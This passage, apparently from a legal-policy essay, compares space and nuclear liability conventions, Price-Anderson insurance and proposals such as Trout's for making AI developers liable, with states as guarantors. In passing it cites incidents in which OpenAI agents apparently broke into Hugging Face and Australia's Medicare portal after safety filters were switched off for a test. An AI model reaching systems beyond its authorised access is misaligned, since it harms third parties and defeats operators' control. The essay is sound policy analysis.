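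Lee, in *Autonomous Weapons, War Crimes, and Accountability*, comes closest to proposing a treaty on AI itself. He thinks a complete ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic and wants a new agreement, modelled on the Outer Space Treaty, to control how AI develops and stop the unlimited spread of such weapons. He credits the 1967 treaty with keeping missiles out of orbit. This gives it too much credit, because it bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not conventional weapons. Lee is also writing about war, and he does not claim to offer a "grand solution".

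A web search for proposals to apply the 1972 Convention's rule to AI in general found only work on AI in space. The search may have missed one, but the position is not familiar in the literature. Defending it means going further than Crootof, Geiss and Walton, who discuss weapons and hacking operations that belong to states or have state sponsors. An AI treaty would have to make a state pay for a private company's accident even if the state neither ordered it nor knew about it, as space law already does.

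### When the satellite flies itself

Space lawyers have begun to ask how the 1972 Convention would work when an AI system controls the satellite. Suppose the system chooses the wrong moment for re-entry and the wreckage lands on a village in Peru. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a working group paper that is not the institute's formal position, finds little difficulty here, because Peru would not have to prove fault. Li quotes Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden, who agree that the launching state pays for damage on the ground however autonomous its satellite is.

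The AI matters much more if the same satellite hits another one in orbit, because the claimant must then prove fault. The working group asks whether the satellite's operator or the company that developed the AI would be at fault if the system failed to steer out of the way. It thinks claimants used to struggle mostly to get evidence, whereas AI makes it unclear what negligence or intent would mean. Li adds that one system may have analysed the data and another acted on it, and that the Convention sets no standard for judging whether either decision was faulty. Some members of the group think this is exaggerated and would treat an AI failure like any other software fault.

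This comparison is useful to supporters of an AI treaty because the same technology causes serious problems for the fault-based rule but almost none for the rule that doesn't require fault. However, the examples are hypothetical.

Li, by contrast, doubts that absolute liability suits AI at all, for three main reasons. Launching states no longer control what their objects do, since the AI decides. Victims can find out more than they could in 1972. And space flight has become safer, so the exceptional danger that justified absolute liability has shrunk.

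The point about control is the weakest, because the Convention never depended on a state controlling its satellite at the moment of the accident. Usually nobody is controlling a satellite by the time it falls on someone, as with Cosmos 954. The state could control whether to launch it, and that remains true when there is an AI on board.

Li's claim about information is hard to reconcile with the rest of his article. His evidence is public websites about rockets, a survey of AI in space and some published accident investigations, and Peru could not learn from any of these why the AI chose the wrong moment. A few pages later, discussing collisions in orbit, he says that fault is hard to prove because AI decisions are unpredictable and difficult to decipher. Fault would be equally hard to prove in the case of the village, for the same reason.

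The argument from safety is better, but it can support either side. If accidents are rare, victims will seldom need a generous rule, but states will also pay little for having one. The argument may not yet apply to AI, given the incidents of 2026.

Li's proposal is more cautious than his criticisms. He would keep absolute liability for satellites whose AI had not been properly certified, and use a fault rule with clear standards of care for the rest. Certification would cover safety, reliability, how far people can understand the system's decisions, and whether they can override them. Until countries widely accept such standards, he would keep the present rule unchanged. Hurova (2024), in *The Nuances of Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence for Irresponsible Space Activity*, finds that existing AI rules do not make space law fully compatible with AI, so wide acceptance may take some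 time. Applied to AI in general, Li's approach would mean absolute liability now and a milder rule once governments knew how to certify a model, which a supporter of the treaty could accept.

The 1972 Convention does not cover ordinary AI. The working group reports continuing debate over whether a space object must be physical. Even under the broadest definition, an AI agent that reaches a hospital through the internet is not a space object, so victims on the ground would need a new treaty.

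### Paying for a company the state does not control

Li thinks it may be unfair to make a state pay for an AI system's independent decisions, particularly if a private company built the system and the state has little influence over it. Many people would say the same about OpenAI and the United States. American officials did not choose the company's tests or know what its agents were doing in Australia, and American taxpayers were even less involved.

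Somebody has to bear the loss, though, and the Australian public had no influence over OpenAI either. It seems fairer to place the loss on the government that could have licensed the company and did not than on a foreign government that could not have. A government's lack of control is partly the result of its decision not to regulate. For space activities, governments decided to supervise private companies and accept liability for their accidents.

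Geiss also argues that a state that benefits from a risky technology should be liable for the resulting damage. He had armies in mind, which get the whole benefit of the weapons they use. A government gets only part of the benefit from a successful AI company, through taxes, jobs and influence abroad, so the argument is weaker for civilian AI. It probably still has some force for governments that treat leadership in AI as a national goal.

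The taxpayers' complaint concerns what happens after the state has paid. Suppose the accident in Porto spread through the Portuguese health service and cost €900 million, and the British firm had €60 million of insurance. Britain would owe Portugal the full amount, and British law would determine who paid the uninsured €840 million. If the law made the firm liable without limit, taxpayers would lose only what the firm could not pay. If it capped the firm's share at €60 million, taxpayers would pay the rest, and the firm would have less reason to guard against the largest accidents.

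The complaint is stronger for a state that only hosts data centres. The working group raises the case of a state whose servers run an AI system developed by a company in another country, and leaves open whether the host state could be liable if the system malfunctions or hackers take it over. A small host country may have few officials who understand the systems running there, and it has far less power over the developer than the United States has over OpenAI. The argument from licensing and inspection therefore doesn't apply to it. A treaty based on that argument would have to make the state that can supervise the developer liable, and that state is harder to identify once other people have copies of the system.

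### Whether payment becomes permission

If the treaty required states only to pay for damage, a government could let its companies do things that ought to be forbidden and pay when something went wrong. It might treat compensation the way a rich driver may treat a parking fine, as the price of a convenient space rather than a reason not to park on the pavement.

Crootof's work shows that it is reasonable to worry that liability would let states pay for damage and continue the conduct that caused it. Quoting the legal scholar John Coffee, she writes that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits", and she wants a law of torts for autonomous weapons because she thinks they are too useful to forbid. She counts a limited "grey zone" in which states can keep experimenting among the benefits of making them liable for cybertorts, but people who want the experimenting to stop would disagree.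 Human Rights Watch (2015), which wants fully autonomous weapons banned, argues that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the individuals involved. It says that punishing a guilty person deters others, satisfies victims and avoids collective blame. A payment from the treasury does little of this, and the whole population bears the cost.

The history of Cosmos 954 supports the objection to some extent. The Soviet Union resumed launching satellites with nuclear reactors in 1980, while it was still negotiating with Canada. It had redesigned them so that the reactor core would separate and burn up more completely, which is the sort of improvement that putting a price on damage is supposed to encourage. But another of these satellites, Cosmos 1402, came down over the oceans in early 1983. Nobody had banned them, and the price was low because Canada had received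 only about a fifth of its costs.

The remedy is to have prohibitions as well as liability, since making someone pay for conduct does not make it lawful. A man who breaks his neighbour's jaw can go to prison and also owe her damages. Crootof makes the same point about war, where one act can be both a war crime and a war tort. Geiss starts from the rule that an army must not field a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Strict liability then covers accidents caused by weapons that meet this requirement. He also wants detailed duties to reduce the risk beforehand, such as automatic shut-off devices and real-time monitoring. Under general international law, a state that has broken a rule must likewise stop the breach as well as pay for it.

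Space law also combines prohibition with liability. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit and makes states liable for damage caused by the objects they launch. Nobody reads the liability provision as permission to break the ban and compensate for the damage. The 1972 Liability Convention is harsher on a launching state that has broken international law.

An AI treaty could do something similar. For example, it might forbid companies to test hacking agents on a live internet connection unless someone can disconnect them, and make a company's home state pay for damage whether or not the company obeyed. Liability cannot supply the prohibition, so governments would have to agree on it separately. They might accept the payments, which cost nothing until there is an accident, and put off the harder negotiations about what to forbid.

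## How the nuclear liability conventions work

Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear installation, such as a power station or a fuel factory, pays for the damage caused by an accident. For falling satellites, by contrast, governments pay. The operator is the company or body that the national authorities recognise as in charge of the installation. The installation state is the state where the installation stands, or under whose authority it runs. If a private French reactor contaminated farms in Germany, the farmers would claim from the French company, in a French court, without having to prove that anyone had been careless. These treaties would not make France, as the installation state, liable, though it might have to contribute public money.

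A government that runs a nuclear plant itself can still be the defendant. It has the same liability and defences as a private operator, and it cannot plead state immunity in the court that hears the claims.

The Paris Convention is essentially a Western European treaty, while any country may join the Vienna Convention. Two further treaties add public money for compensation. The Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963 is open only to Paris members, and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation of 1997 is open to countries in either system and to others with similar laws. A Joint Protocol of 1988 lets victims in Vienna countries claim under the Paris Convention, and victims in Paris countries claim under the Vienna Convention, provided that the victim's country and the country of the nuclear installation have both joined the protocol.

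Governments agreed in 2004 to rewrite the Paris Convention, raising the amounts and widening the kinds of damage it covers. The new text, set out in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2021), took effect only on 1 January 2022. The agency, the OECD body in charge of the treaty, lists 16 signatories, including France, Germany, Britain and Turkey. Austria and Luxembourg signed the original convention but never ratified it.

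According to its preamble, the Paris Convention aims to compensate victims adequately without hindering the development of nuclear energy. Victims don't have to prove fault, and they know whom to sue. The industry benefits because only one defendant, who can be insured, is liable for each accident, and most countries limit how much that defendant can owe.

### What a victim has to prove

A claimant has to show that a nuclear incident in the installation, or one involving nuclear substances that came from it, caused the damage. Suttenberg (2016), a lawyer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Who Pays?* that the drafters dropped the fault requirement because the technology is so complex that an ordinary claimant would struggle to show what the operator had done wrong.

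The operator's liability is strict but not quite absolute, as it is under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, because the operator has a few defences. It is not liable for an accident directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. A court may also reduce or refuse compensation to a victim who caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, if national law allows it. Older versions of the Paris Convention also excused the operator after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, such as an earthquake, unless national law provided otherwise. The 2004 protocol removed that defence.

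Death, injury and damage to property always count. Other kinds of loss count to the extent that the law of the court hearing the case allows:

- economic loss that follows from injury or damage to property
- the cost of restoring a damaged environment, unless the damage is insignificant
- lost income from using the environment, such as a fishing fleet's
- the cost of reasonable preventive measures, and any damage those measures cause

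Preventive measures can begin before any radiation has escaped, as long as there is a grave and imminent threat, so the cost of evacuating a town may be recoverable even if engineers regain control of the reactor in time to prevent a release. A government seeking clean-up costs, as Canada did after Cosmos 954, could rely on a clause in the amended Paris Convention, but it would still have to persuade the court that its measures were reasonable.

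The operator cannot use the scheme to recover the cost of its own ruined plant. If a nuclear accident and something else, such as a chemical fire, cause damage that nobody can reasonably separate, the convention treats all of it as nuclear damage.

### One defendant and one court

Channelling directs all claims to the operator, so victims cannot sue suppliers or others. Suppose a Swedish firm sells a French power station a defective pump, and the pump causes an accident. Victims can claim from the French operator, or directly from its insurer if national law permits, but not from the Swedish firm, however badly it made the pump. The operator can normally recover what it pays from the firm only if their contract expressly allows it. Otherwise it can recover only from an individual who meant to cause nuclear damage.

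Because the conventions channel liability to the operator, victims don't have to find out which of several hundred suppliers made the part that failed. A pump maker doesn't have to insure itself against the loss of a whole region, which it probably could not do, and insurers can put all their cover for a plant into a single policy. But a careless supplier has less to fear from an accident, which the operator has to make up for by inspecting what it buys and writing a right of recourse into its contracts.

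The rule also covers nuclear material in transit between plants. Liability passes from the sending operator to the receiving operator at the time set in their written contract or, if the contract sets none, when the receiving operator takes charge of the material. An operator that sends fuel to a country outside the convention remains liable until the fuel is unloaded there. A claimant should therefore always be able to identify one operator who is liable for the material, even if it has been stolen.

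The courts of the country where the accident happened have exclusive jurisdiction, and that country must choose a single court to hear all the claims. If the accident happens outside the territory of any member, or nobody can tell where it happened, the courts of the installation state normally have jurisdiction. Once a judgment is final and enforceable, every other member must enforce it without reexamining the merits. Members must also let the compensation cross their borders freely.

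The court must treat all victims alike, regardless of nationality or residence. A foreign government can bring one action on behalf of its residents if they agree, but they can also sue without its help. This is an advantage over the space regime, in which victims depend on a government that may prefer not to make a claim. The disadvantage is that a Bavarian farmer harmed by a nuclear accident in France must sue in a French court, and French law will determine much of what he can recover.

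The convention also protects people in some countries that have not joined it. Ireland, for instance, has no nuclear installations, so Irish victims of an accident at a British plant could claim from the British operator. A non-member that has its own reactors must normally offer equivalent protection in return.

Victims have 30 years from the accident to sue over death or injury and ten years for other damage. National law may add a shorter limit of at least three years, starting when the victim knew, or should have known, about both the damage and the operator liable. The 30-year period matters because cancers can take decades to appear. A victim who sues in time may increase the claim if the illness gets worse, provided the court has not given final judgment. But causation becomes harder to prove over time, and even under strict liability, someone who develops cancer 25 years after an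 accident has to show that the reactor caused it.

### Caps and compulsory insurance

The amended Paris Convention requires each member to make its operators liable for at least €700 million per accident. A member may cap liability at that figure or a higher one, or leave it unlimited. The minimum can be as low as €70 million for installations that could do less harm, such as small research reactors, and €80 million for transport. These figures were a large increase for some countries. France's limit in June 2014 was €91.5 million, which Suttenberg calls "paltry".

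Operators must carry insurance or other financial security up to the amount that the convention requires. An insurer has to give the authorities two months' notice before cancelling, and cannot cancel cover for a shipment while it is in transit. The money can be used only to compensate for damage from nuclear accidents.

A liability cap allows compulsory insurance to cover everything an operator may owe, for example when both are set at €700 million. Without a cap, victims have a claim on the rest of the company's assets, but nobody has set that money aside, and an accident large enough to exhaust the insurance may also ruin the company. However, Suttenberg cites an insurance specialist, Mark Tetley, who wrote in 2006 that €700 million exceeded what the market could then provide, and that insurers would cover almost no form of environmental liability.

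If the operator's insurance is unavailable or too small to pay the claims that victims have established, the installation state must provide the money, up to at least €700 million. For example, if an insurer collapsed after an accident in Belgium, the Belgian treasury would have to pay instead. The state's duty does not depend on whether its inspectors did their job well.

The amended Vienna Convention sets lower amounts, measured in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on a basket of currencies. The operator's minimum liability is 300 million SDRs, or about US$420 million at the September 2016 rate. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a state can instead set the operator's liability at 150 million SDRs if it provides public funds to bring the total to at least 300 million.

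### The public layers

The Brussels Supplementary Convention raises the total compensation available to €1.5 billion per accident. Its current amounts come from the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention* (2004). The table compares them with those of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation.

| Who provides the money | Brussels Supplementary Convention | Convention on Supplementary Compensation |
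|---|---|---|
| Operator, through its insurance | At least €700 million | 300 million SDRs, together with the installation state |
| Installation state | The gap between the operator's amount and €1.2 billion | Whatever the operator does not cover of the 300 million SDRs |
| All member states together | €300 million | About 350 million SDRs if every nuclear state joined |
| Total | €1.5 billion | About 650 million SDRs |

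Under the Brussels Supplementary Convention, the installation state covers the gap between the operator's amount and €1.2 billion. Its share is usually given as €500 million, which is correct if the operator's amount is the minimum of €700 million. If a country requires its operators to cover €1 billion, the state's share falls to €200 million, and if it requires €1.2 billion, the state's share falls to zero. A government can therefore protect its taxpayers by making the industry insure itself for more.

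The member states share the remaining €300 million, raising 35% of it in proportion to each country's gross domestic product and 65% in proportion to the thermal power of its reactors, which is the heat they produce rather than the electricity. A member with 20% of the group's GDP and 40% of its reactor power would pay 33% of the pool, or €99 million. A member with 5% of the GDP and no reactors would pay just over €5 million. Countries without reactors contribute because members promise to help each other's victims, but most of the cost falls on the countries that create the risk.

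The Brussels funds are mainly for damage suffered in member countries, including their maritime zones. Irish victims of a British accident could claim from the operator under the Paris Convention, but they could not draw on the Brussels funds because Ireland is not a member of that system. Governments are evidently more willing to make operators compensate foreign victims than to compensate them with public money.

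The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* has a similar purpose but aims at worldwide membership. Governments adopted it in September 1997, but it entered into force only in April 2015, after Japan joined. The United States is a member, although it belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention.

Once compensation for an accident uses up the 300 million SDRs, every member pays into a pool at a rate of 300 SDRs for each megawatt of thermal capacity in its reactors. Together the members add another tenth of the total, divided according to their assessed shares of the United Nations budget. A typical large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it adds about 900,000 SDRs to its country's contribution, and a country with 50 such reactors would pay 45 million SDRs before the UN-based part. Half of the pool is reserved for damage outside the installation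 state, which gives foreign victims some protection against a government that puts its own citizens first.

The size of the pool depends on which states join. Suttenberg takes the figure of about 350 million SDRs from the German nuclear lawyer Norbert Pelzer, who thought it unlikely that every nuclear state would join. Even if they all did, the whole scheme would provide less than US$1 billion at 2016 exchange rates.

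### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Authorities in several countries destroyed food or restricted its sale, and some British hill farmers could not sell their sheep freely until 2012. Nobody has an exact figure for the total damage, partly because the Soviet Union had no formal compensation system and later broke up. In 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the damage could come to hundreds of billions of dollars, most of it inside the Soviet Union.

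The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, so foreign victims of the Chernobyl accident had no claim under either. Membership would not have helped them much, because the original Vienna Convention allowed a state to limit the operator's liability to US$5 million, at the dollar's 1963 gold value.

Governments could still have claimed against the Soviet Union under general international law, but none brought a formal claim. Suttenberg collects several explanations. Gunther Handl, writing two years after the accident, thought that some European governments cared more about Soviet cooperation in managing the consequences than about money. He also noted that Moscow soon gave one affected country a favourable trade agreement, which he regarded as informal compensation. Birnie, Boyle and Redgwell, in a leading textbook on environmental law, say that governments were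 unsure of the legal basis for a claim and had no treaty that bound the Soviet Union. Governments with their own reactors were also reluctant to set a precedent that others might later use against them. Linda Malone added that the Soviet Union would probably have refused to obey a judgment.

Most of these explanations would have applied even if the law had been completely clear. A government that expects to need the other side's help, or fears being sued next time, may well decide not to claim. The Paris and Vienna conventions avoid part of this problem by letting victims sue the operator directly. But they cover only accidents in countries that have joined them, and the Soviet Union had joined neither when the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986.

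### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan did not then belong to any of the nuclear liability conventions, but its own law of 1961 had a similar design. It made the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), solely liable for the damage, without proof of fault.

Japanese law, unlike most, put no limit on the operator's liability, and it required ¥120 billion of financial cover for a large site. By April 2016 Tepco had paid more than ¥5.7 trillion in compensation for the Fukushima accident, nearly 50 times the required cover. Suttenberg converts the compensation to about US$44 billion, more than 20 times what the Brussels system would provide. Payments have continued since.

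Tepco could not raise that much money. The 1961 law provided that the government should assist an operator whose liability exceeded its cover, but only with parliament's approval. In 2012 the government in effect nationalised Tepco with a ¥1 trillion rescue. It also set aside ¥2.4 trillion for compensation, which Tepco and the other nuclear utilities were to repay over many years.

Unlimited liability did help victims. Tepco's debt to them had no cap, so the government had to either support the company or let it fail while it still owed money to people who had lost their homes. If Japan had capped Tepco's liability at ¥120 billion, any further help would have been at parliament's discretion. But the victims got their money because a rich state chose to finance the company, and a poorer one might not have been able to.

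The Fukushima accident did not test how a state treats foreign victims, because no neighbouring state claimed compensation. Winds carried most of the fallout out to sea, and the radiation that reached China, Korea and the western United States was detectable but, according to most experts, not a serious threat. After a smaller accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, victims received about US$71 million in total, mostly for losses such as wages and evacuation costs. The conventions' funds could easily cover an accident of that size today.

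### Whether the state should pay for damage abroad

Suttenberg uses an imaginary accident to show where the system fails. A French reactor contaminates the Black Forest and part of France, causing €100 billion of damage in each country. Much of Germany's share is the cost of restoring forests, rivers and a national park. Suttenberg assumes that French law caps the operator's liability at €2 billion. With €500 million from France and €300 million from the members' pool, €2.8 billion would be available to meet claims of €200 billion.

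Even that total may be too high. The Brussels protocol requires the installation state to add money only until compensation reaches €1.2 billion, so the state would add nothing if the operator covered €2 billion. The fund would then be at most €2.3 billion, or a little over 1% of the claims.

Suttenberg expects that, after a public outcry, the French government would compensate the remaining French victims and leave Germany to clean up the Black Forest itself. He fears that this would undermine the principle of equal treatment. But it would probably be lawful under the conventions. Above €700 million, the Paris Convention allows a state to pay extra compensation on terms that depart from its other rules. Members of the Brussels Supplementary Convention have given up that freedom for the money they provide under its scheme, which ends at €1.5 billion. Above that amount, neither treaty would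 stop France from compensating only its own people.

Germany could then turn to general international law, because the Paris Convention does not affect states' rights and duties under that law. Suttenberg argues that France should pay the shortfall whether or not its regulators were careless, because it authorised an activity that it knew could do enormous harm and benefited from the electricity. He cites the polluter-pays principle and the International Law Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss, which would make the operator strictly liable and have the state of origin ensure that more money is available if the operator's is not enough.

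Other lawyers read the law more narrowly. Handl found in 1988 that state practice did not support strict state liability as a rule of customary international law, even for nuclear power. Alan Boyle thinks the International Court of Justice settled the question of strict liability in the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, when it described Uruguay's duty as one of due diligence. Suttenberg replies that the court was interpreting a particular river treaty, and that it also examined whether the mill had harmed the river, which would have been unnecessary if only Uruguay's diligence mattered.

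That reply shows that *Pulp Mills* left some room for argument, but it doesn't establish that states are strictly liable. The 2006 principles aren't binding, and the polluter-pays principle most naturally applies to the operator, the company that ran the reactor. Governments' silence after Chernobyl doesn't support Suttenberg's argument either. His argument is better as a reason for governments to accept a new rule, since he is surely right that no single company can pay for a disaster on this scale. He admits that any such case would be bitterly contested.

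A claim against France would also lack much of what makes the nuclear conventions useful. Only Germany could bring it, and the International Court of Justice could hear it only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction. People in the Black Forest would probably wait years for a decision on who should pay. However, Germany might recover far more, because general international law does not cap compensation.

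Even if Germany won, Suttenberg expects that under either system it would recover only the reasonable cost of restoring the forest. In his example, an accident destroys the habitat of an endangered bird. Restoring the habitat would cost US$10 billion, but establishing the birds in a similar place a hundred kilometres away would cost US$1 billion, so a court might award only the smaller sum. Under the Paris Convention, a French court would make that decision about the German forest.

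## The case for nuclear-style liability on AI developers, with states as guarantors

The United States passed its nuclear liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, in 1957, three years before the Paris Convention. Most proposals for nuclear-style liability on AI developers start from this Act. Like the conventions, it makes the company that runs the reactor carry insurance and bear the cost of an accident. It promises less public money than the Paris Convention, a difference that people who cite it as a model for AI often overlook.

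### The Price-Anderson Act today

The owner of a large American reactor must buy the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million per site. Only one group of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells this coverage. Its average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, or 0.3% of the amount insured, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

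If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all the other large reactors have to contribute as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the maximum at about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. The pool's 95 members are the 94 licensed reactors, a number that the Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) still gave in August, and one closed reactor in California that continues to take part. Insurance and the pool together come to about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability. No reactor has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year, so collecting the whole pool would take more than six years.

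If damage exceeds the limit, the Act commits Congress to consider further relief but does not say where the money would come from. The United States is therefore a weaker guarantor than Paris Convention states, which must cover any shortfall in the operator's insurance up to at least €700 million. The federal government did promise money in 1957, when private insurers would cover only $50–65 million. For reactors under 100 megawatts, it still pays for damage above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

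American law doesn't stop victims from suing a supplier, but the reactor owner's insurance pays the damages. After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", owners must also give up most of their legal defences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not qualify, but insurers paid anyway, including advances for living expenses to families who had left the area.

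No American accident has cost more than the owner's own insurance could pay, so nobody knows how well the industry pool would work. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion. Press estimates of the damage from Fukushima exceed $90 billion.

### Trout's proposal

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, adapted this system to AI in two short workshop papers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Ordinary law would still govern everything else.

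The developer of the model would be strictly liable for a Critical AI Occurrence. It could argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the damage or failed to limit it, but it would lose most other defences. Its liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

Strict liability alone does not need a nuclear model. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, draws on the American rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Trout would add compulsory insurance to change how developers behave before an accident. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a start-up with $200 million has little more reason to prevent a $10 billion accident than a $200 million one. An insurer that might have to pay the full $10 billion would charge for the risk in advance.

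Trout also worries that AI development may reward the company that most underestimates the danger, because it spends less on precautions and releases its models sooner. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth. An insurance premium makes even an optimistic company pay now for an uncertain future loss.

He also expects insurers to act as inspectors. They have no past AI catastrophes on which to base their premiums, so they would have to study how one might happen and examine the companies. He thinks they would fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules as well. Insurers in a competitive market hesitate to do such work because their rivals benefit without paying. Catastrophe insurers would probably have to pool their money, as nuclear insurers did, and so would have fewer rivals.

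His evidence from the nuclear industry is encouraging. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. The owners' mutual insurer requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

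That episode shows what fellow owners can do, which differs slightly from what an insurer can do. The institute was founded in December 1979, after Three Mile Island had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends a similar body for AI companies, though it acknowledges that nuclear plants are harder to hide than model weights. American reactors also have a federal regulator that can shut them down. Trout claims that insurers would help regulators learn what to require, not that insurers could replace them.

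### The state as insurer of last resort

Some AI accidents could cost more than any group of insurers would agree to cover. For these, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government programme that developers of models above a certain size would have to join. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would guarantee their liability for disasters that private insurers could not cover.

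The fee is meant to rise with the risk. Trout criticises the old federal nuclear fees, which multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so that an owner could reduce the fee only by building a smaller plant. He proposes regularly surveying independent experts and developers on how likely a given disaster is for a model of a given size. The developers know most about their models but have a reason to play down the danger.

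To encourage honest answers, the survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and also predict what others will say. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to call a disaster likely and 30% actually do, those who called it likely earn more. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly as long as they expect most others to be honest. Trout would have independent experts heavily outnumber developers, and he might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. He concedes that the method needs more testing.

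The fees would help pay for safety research, with the government adding most to the projects that attracted the most contributors. But Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing used in training, which partly recreates the problem he found in the nuclear fees. If developers paid the same rate for every model of a given size, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. A developer could lower its fee only by training smaller models or by helping to make the whole industry safer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the relevant decisions included switching off safety filters for a test, which a fee based only on the size of the training run would not have taken into account.

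Trout accepts that the government could not pay for the very worst outcomes either, so for a catastrophe that ended human civilisation the fee would work purely as a tax on risk. He also wants the programme to expire or to shift more of the burden to companies over time. Price-Anderson has shifted the burden but has not expired. According to the U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress first authorised the government's indemnities for only ten years. Congress has kept extending them, most recently until the end of 2065, but for large reactors the industry pool has replaced the original federal money.

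Nuclear-style insurance for AI reached a wider public in November 2025, when the Financial Times ran the headline "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance, says Yoshua Bengio". Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, was more tentative in his own post about the article. He wrote that liability insurance could be an excellent market incentive for safety and was "an option worth considering" (Bengio, 2025). He did not say how large the cover should be or whether governments should add to it.

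Others have since filled in some of the details. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that private companies should bear the first layers of loss from an AI catastrophe and the government should cover losses beyond that. In return, the government could demand better security, more openness and contributions to the cost. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also takes the Price-Anderson Act as its model. Both proposals would commit more public money than the Act now does, at least for large reactors.

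These are mainly proposals for one country's law. Trout does not discuss victims abroad, and an American scheme would not necessarily pay them. To protect the Portuguese hospital in the earlier example, governments would have to add the international parts of the Paris Convention, such as equal treatment of foreign victims and a duty on the home state to pay when the insurance falls short. The hospital could then claim from the British developer without proving fault, though it would probably have to sue in London, and Britain would guarantee a minimum sum.

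### Tran's comparison of cross-border schemes

Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics is one of the few writers to consider how such a system might work between countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares nuclear liability with vaccine compensation and with international responses to financial crises. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international programmes linked to the World Health Organization, Unicef and the vaccine-sharing scheme Covax compensated people for serious side effects regardless of fault. They could reach people in war zones and in countries with weak courts, where a right to sue would have been of little use.

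Victims in all these systems, including the nuclear one, have a single place to seek compensation. Tran thinks AI will probably need some mixture of strict liability, common funds, channelling and risk-sharing between states, but spends much of the article explaining why that would be difficult and does not recommend a particular design.

Tran's main objection is to using public money. Governments underwrote vaccines because everyone needed them urgently. Private companies build most AI for profit, and its benefits are less clearly public. If the state promises to pay for these companies' accidents, taxpayers would cover the losses while shareholders keep the profits, and countries might compete for AI companies by offering weaker regulation. Tran finds that scholars are more willing to accept full state backing when the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from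 it.

That seems a good reason to limit the state's share, but a less persuasive reason to have none, because foreign victims may otherwise bear the loss, and they received neither the profits nor the tax revenue. A state guarantee can also leave the developer owing the money. After Fukushima, the Japanese government advanced compensation that Tepco and the other utilities were to repay.

Tran also raises practical problems. An insurance requirement on the scale of the Paris Convention's could exclude countries with little capital, but letting each country set its own amount, as the Vienna Convention largely did, produces uneven protection. Countries without large AI companies may refuse to help pay for the accidents of countries that have them. Rivalry between the United States and China would make any agreement harder.

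Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which is a problem for Trout's definition as well. The OpenAI model that got into Australia's Medicare portal did little financial damage. Whether it "easily could have" caused a catastrophe is arguable, since the portal was separate from the systems holding personal records. The answer would decide whether Services Australia could claim without proving fault, and whether it could sue anyone other than OpenAI. Someone would need the authority to decide this quickly, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has for reactors.

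### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability limit an unjustified subsidy, because it protects owners from the full cost of the worst accidents and reduces what they spend on insurance. Supporters reply that the Act secures money that victims might not otherwise get, or might get only after years in court.

Trout accepts that a liability cap could make a developer less careful, but he points out that bankruptcy already works as a cap. If a developer with $5 billion causes $100 billion of damage and has no compulsory insurance, victims get at most $5 billion. They would get the full $100 billion if liability were capped at that amount and the developer had to insure for all of it. He therefore wants a cap well above what the developer could pay by itself. He doubts that raising it much beyond $200 billion would make companies more careful, and thinks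 it would mainly cause them to do less.

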